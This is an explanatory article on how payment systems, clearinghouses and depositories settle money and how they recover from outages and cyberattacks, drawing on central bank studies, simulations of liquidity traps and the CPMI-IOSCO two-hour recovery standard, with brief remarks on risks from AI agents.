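# Operational resilience of payment systems as AI agents enter finance

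## What do payment systems and clearinghouses do, and what does resilience mean for them?

A payment system is a set of rules, accounts and computers that moves money between banks, so that a customer of one bank can pay a customer of another. A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and seller in a financial trade and guarantees the deal to both. A securities depository records who owns which shares and bonds. Regulators call these systems financial market infrastructure and supervise them closely because a failure in one affects every bank that uses it.

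T2, the system through which banks in the euro area pay each other, settled €1,932.8 billion on an average day in 2025, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). At that rate, it settles the equivalent of the euro area's yearly output about every eight working days. AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little human input, are starting to appear at several points around such systems. Tracing how a payment moves helps show where they could do harm.

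### A salary payment

Eight in ten UK employees get their wages through Bacs, the country's system for bulk payments, which takes three days. On the first day, an employer that banks with Bank A sends Bacs a file listing each worker's pay, sort code and account number. On the second, Bacs delivers the entries to the workers' banks. On the third, Bank A debits the employer at the same moment as Bank B credits an employee who banks there. Bacs warns employers to check the sort codes and account numbers because it uses nothing else to direct the money. If an employer enters a wrong digit and the result matches someone else's account, the wages go to that person.

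Bank B has now paid the employee, and Bank A owes Bank B for the payment. The two banks settle this debt through their accounts at the central bank. They use central bank money because, unlike a promise from Bank A, it carries almost no risk of default.

Once every business day, Bacs adds up what each bank owes all the others and sends the Bank of England a single net figure per bank, so banks do not have to settle each salary separately. In an invented example, Bank A's customers pay Bank B's customers £10 million, Bank B's pay Bank C's £8 million, and Bank C's pay Bank A's £5 million. The payments total £23 million, but after netting, Bank A pays in £5 million, Bank B receives £2 million and Bank C receives £3 million.

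### Wholesale, retail, instant and card payments

Netting suits wages and bills, but for very large payments it leaves too much unpaid for too long. Central banks therefore run real-time gross settlement systems, in which banks settle each payment individually and immediately. These include CHAPS in the UK, Fedwire in the United States and T2 in the euro area. These wholesale systems carry few payments but most of the money. CHAPS handles about 0.5% of UK payments by number and 92% by value, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. Wholesale systems also carry smaller payments. People use CHAPS to buy houses, and half of all T2 payments in 2025 were for less than €6,770.

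Retail systems instead settle many payments of low value. In 2025, the euro area's instant payment service, TIPS, settled more than six times as many euro payments a day as T2, but their total value was about a thousandth of T2's, at €2.2 billion a day. The gap in value is also large in the United States, where Federal Reserve Financial Services reports a daily average of more than $4.7 trillion for Fedwire, while its instant service, FedNow, averaged $2.3 billion in 2025.

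A payment can be instant for the customer even though the banks may settle it later. TIPS moves central bank money with each payment, at any hour. The UK's Faster Payments credits the recipient almost at once, but the banks settle the net amounts among themselves afterwards. Until they do, the recipient's bank has paid out money it has not yet received. To limit that risk, the Bank of England lets banks set cash aside in advance, and the operator caps what each bank can owe at that amount.

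Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard take longer to settle. The shopper's bank approves the purchase at the till, and the banks later settle the net amounts they owe each other. Shoppers can also dispute a card purchase to get their money back, but people who send CHAPS payments have no such route.

### A share trade

Suppose Broker A sells shares to Broker B on an American exchange. The exchange sends the trade to NSCC, a clearinghouse owned by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). According to DTCC, once NSCC has validated the trade, it guarantees completion even if one of the brokers defaults. To do this, NSCC becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, a step lawyers call novation. It now bears the risk that either broker fails, so it collects margin from both, meaning cash or securities that it can keep if a broker does not pay.

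NSCC then nets each broker's purchases against its sales. According to DTCC's *Key advances in clearance and settlement*, this cuts the value left to settle by 98% on average, though DTCC's sample from late 2018 ($326 billion down to $32 billion a day) comes to 90%. Either way, brokers don't have to transfer most of what they owe each other as long as the clearinghouse is working.

The depository, DTCC's subsidiary DTC, handles the last step. It holds securities for its participants, the banks and firms connected directly to the system, and updates its books to show the new owner while cash moves the other way. CREST, the British equivalent, links the two transfers so that nobody hands over shares without getting paid, an arrangement called delivery versus payment.

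In the UK, Bacs, Faster Payments, the card networks, CHAPS and CREST all settle across accounts in one Bank of England ledger, and LCH, a large clearinghouse, pays and receives through CHAPS directly. The National Audit Office's *The Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system renewal programme* (2025) puts the average value settled in this ledger at around £790 billion a day. Securities trades made up more than half of the total in 2024. Wages, card purchases and other retail payments made up about 1.5%, a share that is small only because they are netted before settlement.

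### Finality and intraday liquidity

Settlement finality is the legal point after which a payment cannot be revoked. An employer can recall a Bacs payment after sending the file, up to a cut-off time, but a CHAPS payment is irrevocable once it settles.

The rule protects whoever receives the money. Suppose the three banks now pay through a real-time gross settlement system. Bank A sends Bank B £10 million, and Bank B uses £8 million of it to pay Bank C. If Bank A could take its payment back, Bank B would be £8 million short, and Bank C could not be sure of keeping the money it received. Because payments are final, each bank can spend what it receives straight away.

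The drawback is that the sender cannot reverse a mistaken or fraudulent payment. If Bank A types £10 million instead of £1 million, or a thief sends the order, the payment is still valid. Bank A has to persuade the recipient to return the money, or sue, and by then the money may have moved through several other accounts. Checking payments before settlement is therefore far more important than trying to correct them afterwards.

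Most banks fund most of their payments from the payments they receive, because paying gross takes a lot of intraday liquidity, the central bank money or credit that a bank can use for payments during one day. If the three banks all sent their payments at the same instant, they would need £23 million between them. If Bank A goes first and the others wait for their receipts, £10 million is enough, all of it Bank A's. Netting needed only £5 million. Central bank balances and the securities that banks pledge for credit have other uses, so a bank that can wait for incoming payments saves money by doing so.

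T2 settles payments in order of arrival while the sender has enough money, and queues them by priority when the sender runs short. Banks can mark a payment as urgent and reserve part of their balance for it. In 2025, urgent payments made up 6.8% of payments by number but more than a fifth by value. The queue does not supply any money, so a bank whose receipts fail to arrive still has to find the cash elsewhere or pay late.

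### What counts as a failure

Operational resilience is the ability to keep critical services running through a disruption, or to restore them in time. Supervisors at the Bank of England want infrastructures to "absorb rather than amplify shocks" and keep serving households and businesses, so a brief computer fault may be tolerable if payments still arrive when people need them. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the UK financial system, has set a tolerance that critical payments should be completed by the end of the day they are due.

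Engineers plan with two narrower measures. The recovery time objective is the longest outage an operator plans for in a critical service, which is two hours for financial market infrastructures. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the operator plans to lose, measured in time before the failure. An objective of five minutes means the last five minutes of entries may be gone when the system returns. Even if T2's daily value were spread evenly over 24 hours, five minutes would hold €6.7 billion of payments.

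How useful these measures are to an operator depends on what has gone wrong. In the simplest case, the system stops, for example because junk traffic blocks its connections or hardware fails. Payments are delayed, but the records are intact, so the operator can pick up where it left off once the system is back. The recovery time objective captures most of what matters in this case.

Corrupted records are worse than an outage, because a quick restart may bring back a ledger that nobody can trust. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), by two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, describes a hypothetical attacker who alters the files that set the order of settlement. The system keeps running, and the operator discovers the problem only when end-of-day settlement produces unexpected liquidity shortfalls. The operator must then work out when the corruption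 began and find the last clean state, which the toolkit calls the "golden point". It can restore everything from there and rebuild the later payments by comparing records with the banks. If the damage is small, it can instead correct the live data while the system keeps running. Restoring from the golden point is more thorough, but it conflicts with finality. A payment that became final at 11:00 is still final when the restored ledger ends at 10:50, so the operator has to recover every such payment from somebody else's records. The standard definitions count the restart and the data checks that follow it separately, and the longest outage that an operator says it can tolerate must cover both.

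A system can also work as designed and carry out false instructions. If a thief orders a transfer with stolen credentials, or a clerk approves a fake invoice, the system settles the payment as usual. There is no downtime or data loss, so the system meets both objectives, but the money is gone and finality makes the loss hard to reverse. Being unable to identify false instructions can also force a system to stop. In another CPMI-IOSCO scenario, an attacker breaks the digital signatures that prove where a message came from. Operators can no longer tell genuine orders from forged ones, and they may have to suspend settlement even though the ledger is undamaged.

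### Where an AI agent can enter

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human input. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note, stress that agents fit badly with settlement, because the same request can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions, whereas a payment system follows fixed rules and its results are final. They see the main danger in letting adaptive software make irreversible payments without proper controls. A customer may have an agent with orders to buy the next book on some subject at the best price. Inside a bank, an agent could decide which payments to send now and which to hold back, and on a trading desk it could place the orders that a clearinghouse must then guarantee. Agents could also affect banks less visibly, through suppliers. If a company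 that runs software for many banks lets agents change that software, one bad change could reach all of them. Attackers can use agents too. CPMI-IOSCO warn that attackers using AI can now find a weakness and produce the means to exploit it within hours, while traditional routines for detecting and repairing weaknesses take days or weeks.

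## What happens to other banks when one bank cannot pay?

A bank whose payment software fails usually cannot send payments but can still receive them. In a real-time gross settlement system, the sender gives the order and the central bank moves the money, so the recipient's computers are not involved. Money therefore builds up in the affected bank's account during the day while the banks it should have paid go without. Those banks were counting on the money for their own payments, so one missing payment soon causes another.

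### A worked example

In this example with made-up figures, five banks hold £140 million between them at the central bank. Bank A has £60 million, B has £40 million, C £10 million, D £20 million and E £10 million. Over the day they owe each other £200 million, and each bank is due to receive exactly as much as it has to pay. The table shows the same payment schedule in three scenarios.

| Payment (£ million) | All banks pay | A cannot send | A cannot send, B hoards |
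|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, A to B, 40 | Settles | Not sent | Not sent |
| 10:00, B to C, 30 | Settles | Settles | Held back |
| 11:00, C to D, 30 | Settles | Settles | C is short |
| 12:00, A to E, 20 | Settles | Not sent | Not sent |
| 13:00, E to D, 20 | Settles | E is short | E is short |
| 14:00, D to A, 50 | Settles | Settles | D is short |
| 15:00, B to A, 10 | Settles | Settles | Held back |
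| Total settled | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Closing balances, A / B / C / D / E | 60 / 40 / 10 / 20 / 10 | 120 / 0 / 10 / 0 / 10 | 60 / 40 / 10 / 20 / 10 |

In the middle version, A's systems fail overnight. B never receives its £40 million from A. It has enough money of its own to pay C and A, but ends the day with an empty account. E has £10 million, owes D £20 million, and was relying on A for the rest. D was not expecting any money from A, but it also ends the day with an empty account because E could not pay. By then A holds £120 million of the £140 million in the system, which is why economists describe such a bank as a trap for liquidity.

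In the last version, B sees at 10:00 that £40 million is missing and decides to keep what it has until it knows more. This hoarding is sensible from B's point of view, but C was relying on B, and D on C and E, so nothing settles. B's caution adds £120 million to the unpaid total, twice what A failed to send. The standstill is complete because the example has only five banks, since real networks offer more routes for money. The closing balances are identical to those of a normal day, so checking balances alone would not reveal the problem.

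Central bank credit can reduce much of this disruption. When A alone is down, a £10 million loan lets E pay D, and then everything settles except A's own payments. When B is hoarding too, C and E need to borrow £30 million between them, and that releases only £100 million of payments. With longer opening hours, every payment can settle without a loan if A recovers in the evening and B starts paying again. A queue sends E's payment to D as soon as E has the money, but it cannot release payments that A never entered.

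### Simulations on the US network

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, simulated a large bank's failure to pay, using the actual payments that American banks sent over Fedwire in 2018. For each day, they removed every payment sent by one of the five most active banks, which together send about half of Fedwire's value, but kept the payments it received. They then recalculated every other bank's balance at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if that balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous thirty days.

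On average, the loss of one of the five banks impairs 31% of the network. The working version, *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020, revised 2021), estimated that it would impair 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank, but only about 6% of banks by number. Most of the damage falls on other very large banks, because they mainly pay each other. Some areas can still be hit hard. In the working version, the impaired banks held an average of 53% of Ohio's deposit market.

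"Impaired" is a statistical label for a bank that has far less money than usual. Such a bank may still have plenty left to pay with, particularly in 2018, when banks held around $2 trillion in reserves (their balances at the Federal Reserve). The estimate also covers only the first day. If the attacked bank stays down, the gap between other banks' balances and their impairment thresholds grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion on the fifth, by which time 37% of banks would have negative balances.

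To study hoarding, the economists assumed that each bank would stop paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming payments by more than they had at any minute of 2018. Hoarding raised the share of the network impaired by only about 1% because, as the closing balances in the example suggest, a bank that holds back payments protects itself but leaves other banks short of money. Its effect is clearer in forgone payments, which can reach more than 2.5 times daily GDP, according to the published article.

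That comparison with GDP makes the disruption sound worse than it is, because Fedwire handles far more money than the country produces. Spread over the 250 days Fedwire was open in 2018, 2.5 times daily GDP is roughly $200 billion, or about 7% of an average day's payments. In the working version, hoarding banks held back payments averaging 0.75 times daily GDP, or about 2% of a day's payments by value, not counting those the attacked bank failed to make. The simulated cascade is therefore much milder than the five-bank one. But the result depends heavily on the threshold at which banks start hoarding, which is set high here. If an attacker announced the attack, banks that had not missed a single payment might start hoarding, and the simulation leaves that out.

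An attack can also do more damage than a hardware fault because the attacker can choose the day. Attacking a large bank on a date when payments are predictably heavy, such as the end of a month, raises the average impact by about 11%. An intruder who had studied the bank's own payment patterns could raise it by about 25%, and one who somehow knew the worst day for the whole network could raise it by 63%.

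*When It Rains, It Pours* (2025), a sequel by the same three economists, applies the exercise to 2020, when the pandemic threw markets into turmoil. At the peak in early March, the loss of a top-five bank would have impaired around 60% of the network, weighted by payments, against about 40% over the whole year. The five-day shortfall for March was almost $1.5 trillion. Trading had pushed up the value of payments, the top five's share of them had risen by about three percentage points, and banks had started sending payments later in the day, as they do when they worry about running short. The scenario used a slightly different threshold and different weights from the 2022 article, so the 40% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 31%, and the comparison within 2020 is more informative.

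### A real attack on a supplier

The simulations assume that the affected bank sends no payments, that nobody finds a workaround and that the central bank does not step in. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) use confidential data to study an attack in which none of these assumptions held. The attack lasted several days and hit a company that supplies core software to banks. To keep the company anonymous, they withhold its name and the attack's dates and exact length.

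Most of the detail is in their 2023 manuscript. The supplier took its systems offline to contain the attack, and more than 50 client banks lost their automatic link to Fedwire. The clients were fairly large, but did not include the very biggest American banks, which connect to Fedwire directly. The clients fell back on a web form or on telephoning the Federal Reserve, which usually accepts three payments per call. Both routes require staff with prior authorisation and the right passwords. On the first day of the attack, 74% of the clients sent at least one payment by the end of the day, compared with 93% normally.

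Compared with other banks paying the same recipients, the clients sent 46% less by value that day. They normally account for 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so the attack disrupted about 0.32% of all payments, instead of the 0.7% it would have disrupted if nobody had switched to another route. This is the basis for the finding that continuity plans cut the damage by more than half. That finding may somewhat overstate the plans' effect, because the 46% is an average over pairs of banks, while the total value that clients sent was 72% lower than a week before. On that measure, the disruption was closer to 0.5%, and the workarounds prevented less than a third of the potential disruption. The published article also reports that large banks did better, whereas in the manuscript the size of the sending bank made almost no difference.

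The trap appeared as the theory predicts. The clients could receive payments but could barely send them, and their reserves rose by 16% relative to those of other banks. Banks that did not use the supplier were affected too. About 60% of the banks that received payments normally got some of them from the supplier's clients, on average 15% of their total. For each additional percentage point of a bank's payments that normally came from those clients, its incoming payments fell by about 0.7% on the first day. The fall was nearly twice as steep at small banks as at large ones.

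How they coped depended on their size. Small banks, especially those with thin reserves, were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, where banks pledge securities or loans in return for short-term credit. Larger banks borrowed in the federal funds market, where almost all the lenders are Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored. The very largest drew down their reserves. Discount window borrowing rose only slightly. At the average exposure, a small bank's estimated chance of borrowing there on the first day increased by less than half a percentage point.

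The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open late. It grants extra time in steps, usually of 15 minutes, and every bank can use it. This reduced the clients' first-day shortfall from 51% to 46% by value. It did not reduce the shortfall in the number of payments, because the clients had prioritized their largest ones, as the Federal Reserve advises. The banks that were short of incoming money used the evenings to catch up with their own payments. The value of payments they sent during normal hours on the first day fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall is just short of significant once the evening is included, and it disappears on later days. Contagion therefore reached the banks next to the clients but spread little further.

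No client regained its connection until the second-to-last day. On the last day, a little over a third of the clients reconnected, which cut the disruption from 0.33% to 0.12% of Fedwire's value.

### Would the same rescue work if several banks failed together?

The event confirms the mechanism in the simulations, but the banks involved were too small to show much about the size of the effect. An average top-five bank sends about 10% of Fedwire's value, roughly fourteen times as much as all of the supplier's clients combined.

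Several important banks could fail at once if they shared a supplier. In the working version of their study, Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of suppliers' customers to simulate the failure of a supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks. The failure impaired banks holding 60% of the banking system's assets, including the supplier's own customers. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) uses a commercial risk model and provides some evidence that suppliers are often more vulnerable than the institutions they serve. It estimates that a catastrophic attack on shared suppliers could cost large banks up to 60 times as much as a routine incident. This estimate covers modelled losses to the firms, mostly from lost business, and does not measure missing payments.

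Small banks are less of a worry, except for the US branches of foreign banks, which have few assets but send very large payments. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for the smallest set of banks whose failure would impair one of the top five. Using only domestic banks with under $10 billion in assets, they found such a set on 23 of the 250 days, and an attacker would have had to pick the right banks. When they added the foreign branches, a set existed on 180 days, and half the time the smallest set had two banks or fewer.

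Extended hours help a bank that is paying slowly or recovers the same evening, but they would be of limited use in a larger failure. The manual routes would not handle a very large bank's payments either. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that in an emergency Fedwire can process only a set of prioritised payments promptly.

Credit is more promising, but it is harder to supply than it looks. In the five-bank example, a second failed bank affects the others in the same way as a bank that hoards money. If A and B are both down, C and E must borrow £30 million. Once they have paid, A and B hold £150 million of the £170 million in the system, so the borrowed money is stuck there too. The next morning C and E start with nothing and must borrow again, which is also why the simulated shortfall grows from billions to a trillion in a working week.

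The discount window lends only against collateral, and the same economists warn that the sums needed could quickly exceed the collateral the affected banks have left. Their trillion-dollar figures somewhat overstate the lending needed, because they measure what it would take to restore banks to near their usual balances, not just to let them pay. Supervisors could also reduce the need by temporarily relaxing the liquidity rules. But the figures could also be too low, because they assume that no one hoards liquidity and no depositors run.

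The central bank can also put money into the system as a whole by buying or lending against securities. When the Federal Reserve added reserves to calm the markets in March 2020, the simulated damage from a cyberattack, weighted by payments, also fell steeply. But the unweighted share of banks that would have been impaired kept rising until the end of the month, possibly because the money had gone mainly to the largest banks. If some of those banks are the ones that cannot send payments, a general injection gives part of the money to banks that already hold too much. Loans to individual banks that are short of money would be better targeted.

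Banks could also protect themselves by stopping payments to the affected bank, so that no more of their money gets trapped there. In the supplier attack they kept paying, because they had to carry out their own customers' orders. Withholding payments also leaves the affected bank's customers without money they are owed, so it replaces one set of late payments with another.

None of this makes the missing payments. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore suggest an emergency processor that could pay on a failed bank's behalf, using a standard backup of its data kept elsewhere. Banks downstream would then have much less reason to hoard cash. The processor would need accurate records. If the attacker has corrupted them, nobody can tell which customers' orders are genuine, and a delay may turn into a loss. In the working version's simulation, the worst-hit 5% of impaired banks would have lost the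 equivalent of at least 37% of their core capital if the missing payments had never arrived. At that point a lender can no longer be sure that a bank asking for cash is solvent, and the discount window is for solvent banks that are short of cash.

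## Why must a payment system restart within two hours, and can it?

Late closing times and central bank loans help only while the payment system is running. If Fedwire or T2 stops, banks cannot use it to pay each other, however much money they hold, and a clearinghouse that stops cannot collect margin or pass on gains. Under international standards, operators should therefore plan to restart within two hours of a failure and to finish settlement the same day. Almost all operators say they could do this after a hardware fault, but several admit they could not if an attacker had corrupted their records. The committees that set the target now advise operators to prepare for missing it.

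### Principle 17

In 2012, CPMI-IOSCO published the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, the standards that regulators in most large economies now apply. Principle 17, on operational risk, calls for every operator to have a business continuity plan that includes a second site and ensures that critical computer systems "can resume operations within two hours following disruptive events". The plan must also let the operator complete settlement by the end of the day of the disruption, "even in case ...", and the operator must test it regularly.

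These requirements apply to the plan. An operator that planned and tested properly can take three hours to recover from an unusual fault without breaking Principle 17. If its plan could not work, it breaks the principle even if it has never had an outage. The phrase about extreme circumstances applies only to the end-of-day rule.

The two-hour target is a rule of thumb from the aftermath of 11 September 2001. In 2003, US regulators asked the main clearing and settlement organisations to aim to recover within two hours, and the banks most active in those markets within four. The central system had to return first because banks cannot settle without it, and everyone had to recover within one business day. In the five-bank example, an outage from 10:00 to noon would delay only the payments due at 10:00 and 11:00, and all seven payments would still settle by the end of the afternoon. If the system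 stayed down into the evening, six of the seven would be left unsettled.

The two-hour rule was designed mainly for fires, floods and power cuts, and it fits cyberattacks less well. In 2014, CPMI concluded that operators might have to give up detailed analysis of an attack to restart within two hours, according to Out-Law's *Restoring payment systems after disruptive cyber attacks could involve compromising analysis*. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) nevertheless kept the target. It asks operators to be able to restart safely within two hours, and settle by the end of the day, even in "extreme but plausible scenarios". It also tells them to use their judgement so that a restart does not make matters worse, and to plan for cases in which they miss the target.

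Central Banking's *CPMI-Iosco launch plan for two-hour cyber attack recovery* reported that operators had 12 months to draw up their plans. Industry sources said in the same publication's *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance* that restarting quickly after an extreme attack would be difficult and even dangerous.

The guidance formally adds nothing to the 2012 principles, but in practice it made them stricter. The 2012 text mentions extreme circumstances only in connection with the end of the day, while the guidance also applies them to the two-hour restart. CPMI-IOSCO's own assessors later relied on this stricter reading.

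### The American, European and British versions

In the United States, the Federal Reserve turned the principles into Regulation HH, a rule for private infrastructures that the government has designated as systemically important and that the Federal Reserve supervises. It requires a plan for recovery within two hours and settlement by the end of the day, and a second site far enough away to face different risks. Since 2024, the plan must also set out how the operator will restore service to affected participants. The rule covers CLS, which settles foreign exchange trades between banks. CLS's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* explains that, under the regulation, at least every two years CLS publishes an account of how it meets the principles. Clearinghouses answer instead to the securities and derivatives regulators, which have their own two-hour rules. The Federal Reserve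 owns Fedwire and holds it to a separate policy based on the same principles.

The European Union has separate laws setting the two-hour requirement for large payment systems, clearinghouses and securities depositories. The rules for depositories, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, require backup systems to start without undue delay, with an unusual exception for cases where this would endanger the integrity of the securities issues or the confidentiality of the data. Even so, a depository must be capable of resuming critical operations within two hours of a disruption.

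The UK adds a measure based on what users experience. Since 2022, the Bank of England has required the infrastructures it supervises to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the greatest disruption to that service that they could accept. An operator can stay within its tolerance by getting payments through some other way while its main system is still down. The time of day also matters. Under the Financial Policy Committee's end-of-day tolerance, for example, a three-hour outage in the morning may be harmless, while a one-hour outage just before closing is not.

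Even that tolerance can be too strict. After its first cyber stress test, the Bank of England accepted that trying to recover by the end of the day could sometimes harm financial stability more than missing that deadline. The consultancy Protiviti quotes this conclusion in *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* to argue against mandated recovery times altogether.

### Why a second site copies the damage

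Operators rely on their second site to meet the target. In the most common design, the main site sends each new entry to the second site and does not treat it as complete until both have stored it. If the main site burns down, the second has all or nearly all the entries and can take over quickly.

CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021), a survey of 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions, found that a significant majority copied data in this way. Some planned for a loss of no more than two minutes of data. Almost all had plans to restart within two hours of a failure other than a cyberattack, but a few aimed for three or four hours and did not intend to change that target.

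The assessors doubted that every plan would work. Most of the infrastructures had their two sites within 25 kilometres of each other, and in one case the sites were 300 metres apart. At least one operator explained that the short distance let staff travel between sites in time to meet the two-hour target. But a flood or transport failure could keep the same staff away from both sites, so in this case the target made the system more vulnerable to a regional disaster.

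Copying is fast because the software does not check whether an entry is right. If an attacker changes a balance at the main site, the second site has the wrong balance moments later. The Industry Working Group, which included staff from DTCC, Euroclear, LCH, the Canadian exchange group TMX, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Australia's central bank, warned in *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* (2021) that copying built for physical failures could carry corrupted data into every backup, including secure "data bunkers". In the group's severe scenarios, which assume that the damage has reached all data centres, switching to another site does not help.

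### A corruption found four hours late

An invented example shows the choice the operator then faces. A real-time gross settlement system is open from 07:00 to 18:00 and settles 500 payments, worth £1 billion, every minute. It immediately copies each entry to a second site. Every hour, on the hour, it saves a full copy to storage that nobody can alter. At 10:20, an intruder replaces one program with a version that sends one payment in every thousand to the wrong bank. At 14:00, after a bank complains that it is short of money, the operator discovers that some payments have gone to the wrong bank and stops the system.

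By then the system has settled 110,000 payments since the intrusion, and about 110 have gone astray. Restoring the last clean copy, from 10:00, would erase 120,000 payments worth £240 billion from the ledger, nearly all of them correct. The example assumes that investigators need two and a half hours to find the altered program and date the change, that installing clean software takes another hour, and that the banks and the operator need three hours to resend and match the missing payments.

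| Choice at 14:00 | Restart | Payments to rebuild | What is wrong at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the second site | 14:15 | None | About 110 payments misdirected, and the altered program will misdirect another 120 by closing time |
| Install clean software and correct the live ledger | 17:30 | None, but 110,000 to check | Some of the 110 errors may still be undiscovered |
| Restore the 10:00 copy | 20:30 | 120,000 | Nothing, if the investigators dated the change correctly |

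Only the first choice meets the two-hour target, and it leaves the attacker's program in control of the system. The other two miss the target and leave four hours of afternoon payments waiting. At normal speed, the system would clear them by 21:30 if the operator corrects the live ledger and by 00:30 if it restores the old copy. Correcting the ledger would therefore allow the payments to clear the same day if every bank stays open late.

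How much the operator has to rebuild depends on how long the corruption went unnoticed, not on its recovery point objective, which is close to zero. Saving a clean copy every five minutes instead of every hour would reduce the 120,000 payments to rebuild by at most 10,000, or 20 minutes' worth. If the operator discovered the change at 10:40, it would have only 20,000 to rebuild. Under the same assumptions, the system would then restart at 14:40 and finish the day's payments at 22:00. The outage would still last four hours because the investigation takes longer than the two-hour target allows.

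If the investigators guess the date wrong and settle on the noon copy, the restored ledger will contain 50 misdirected payments that everyone now believes are correct. The industry group suggests that operators and banks agree in advance on fixed points in the day to which they could all return, which would avoid an argument during the crisis. In a ransomware attack, where data are locked or destroyed instead of altered, the group thinks the latest surviving copy may be better, because it preserves more of the payments that have already become final.

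Operators also differ in what the law lets them do. Some can restart with a little data missing and repair it later, while others must first restore and match every entry. Operators cannot send correcting or reversing transactions where this would put settlement finality in doubt.

The group concluded that a two-hour restart would be very hard in most cases that involve extensive data repair, even with considerable investment. For damage limited to one data centre, it considered same-day recovery and settlement a more realistic and useful goal. Most of its members had to meet the target themselves, so they had a reason to want a looser one, but the steps they describe as slow are also the slow ones in the example.

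### The 2022 assessment

CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022) examined how operators were coping. Thirty-seven infrastructures from 29 jurisdictions volunteered to answer 85 questions, and their answers described the position in February 2021.

A small number of the financial market infrastructures that CPMI-IOSCO assessed had no finished plan for restarting within two hours of a cyberattack, though all were working on one. Some of these also had no plan for what to do if they missed the target. CPMI-IOSCO called this a "serious issue of concern", its most severe category, to be addressed with the highest priority. Another small group had plans but acknowledged that these plans would fail in an extreme attack, such as one that damaged the integrity of the data. CPMI-IOSCO rated this an ordinary issue of concern.

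Three further findings concerned testing. After a significant change to their systems, most operators did not carry out penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, and a significant majority did not check the integrity of their backup data. Multiple operators may not have tested whole scenarios thoroughly. Most operators left critical suppliers and linked infrastructures out of their recovery exercises, even though recovery from corrupted data depends on other firms' records.

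The survey could not show which operators were best prepared. Many identified no extreme attack that would make them miss the two-hour target, but CPMI-IOSCO suspected that some had imagined milder attacks than the operators that admitted a problem. An operator could therefore avoid criticism by considering only milder attacks. Because the answers were anonymous, CPMI-IOSCO could not alert the regulators of the infrastructures that had no plan. The findings are nearly six years old, but they led the committees to produce more practical advice.

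### The 2026 toolkit

CPMI-IOSCO published that advice, the cyber resilience toolkit, in September 2026. A discussion paper on the infrastructures' dependence on outside technology suppliers came out the same day, according to FinTech Global's *BIS and IOSCO push FMIs to shore up cyber defences*. The toolkit is voluntary and does not change the principles or the 2016 guidance. CPMI-IOSCO state that it is unsuitable for judging whether an operator complies with the law. The two-hour target therefore remains in force, but most of the detailed advice on how to handle a missed target safely is optional.

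CPMI-IOSCO warn that an operator that simply restarts within two hours may restore the weakness that let the attacker in. They want the operator to remove the root cause, check the restored data and confirm that the attack has not spread to suppliers or participants, with verification by a trusted third party. The operator should then restart in isolation before reconnecting others. It should also decide in advance which systems matter most and whether they can run without the rest. These conditions have no time limits, and the operator does not control all of them, since a participant that is slow to confirm that its network is clean can delay everyone.

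Some of the suggested preparations would shorten the wait. One is an isolated recovery environment, a separate set of machines on which one team can rebuild while another investigates. In the example, this would save the hour spent installing clean software and bring the restart forward to 19:30. Another is to copy transactions in near real time to storage with no automated connection to the main network, and to compare the copies frequently with the live ledger. This could save far more time, because it could reveal the corruption soon after 10:20.

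Operators disagree with the committees about a third option, the "non-similar facility". This is a second system that does the same core job with different technology, so an attack written for one should fail on the other. The industry group rejected it as impractical in 2021 because the two systems would have to process every transaction identically, the operator would have to fund and protect both, and each would have its own weaknesses. CPMI-IOSCO still recommend considering it, but caution that the extra complexity can undermine the resilience it is meant to provide.

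If an operator cannot restart within two hours, CPMI-IOSCO advise it to settle as much as it can by the end of the day through emergency procedures and, if necessary, to restart fully the next business day. The operator could extend opening hours, take instructions by telephone or secure email, process the most urgent payments partly by hand, or temporarily relax the rule that banks must set money aside in advance. A clearinghouse would prioritize the payments that cover members' daily gains and losses. Settling only some trades could cause further problems.

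These procedures can handle far fewer payments than the systems they replace. Clearing the afternoon's backlog in the example by telephone would take 40,000 calls at three payments per call, the rate banks used in the supplier attack. One fallback in the 2021 survey required participants to send in their transactions on DVD, to be settled in one batch a day. Operators therefore have to choose which payments go through, and CPMI-IOSCO recommend that they set the order of priority in their rulebooks in advance.

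If one bank has malware on its network, the infrastructure may need to disconnect it to protect the others. It can disconnect one participant, several, or all of them. But cutting off a large bank can trap liquidity there, as happened with Bank A in the five-bank example. If a clearinghouse disconnects a member in the middle of a settlement cycle, it also needs another way to tell the member how much to pay and to receive the money. Otherwise, a member with ample funds may default because of a computer problem.

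The industry group considers reconnecting the harder decision. In 2021 it complained that infrastructures had no consistent approach and asked regulators for guidelines. CPMI-IOSCO now offer a five-step model. The bank first establishes what happened and why. It then returns its systems to a trusted state, with evidence, and gives the infrastructure sufficient assurance, which an independent party may verify. It connects and tests the link only after that, and then resumes normal business. Reconnecting took days in the supplier attack, so such a careful procedure can easily take longer than a two-hour or same-day target allows.

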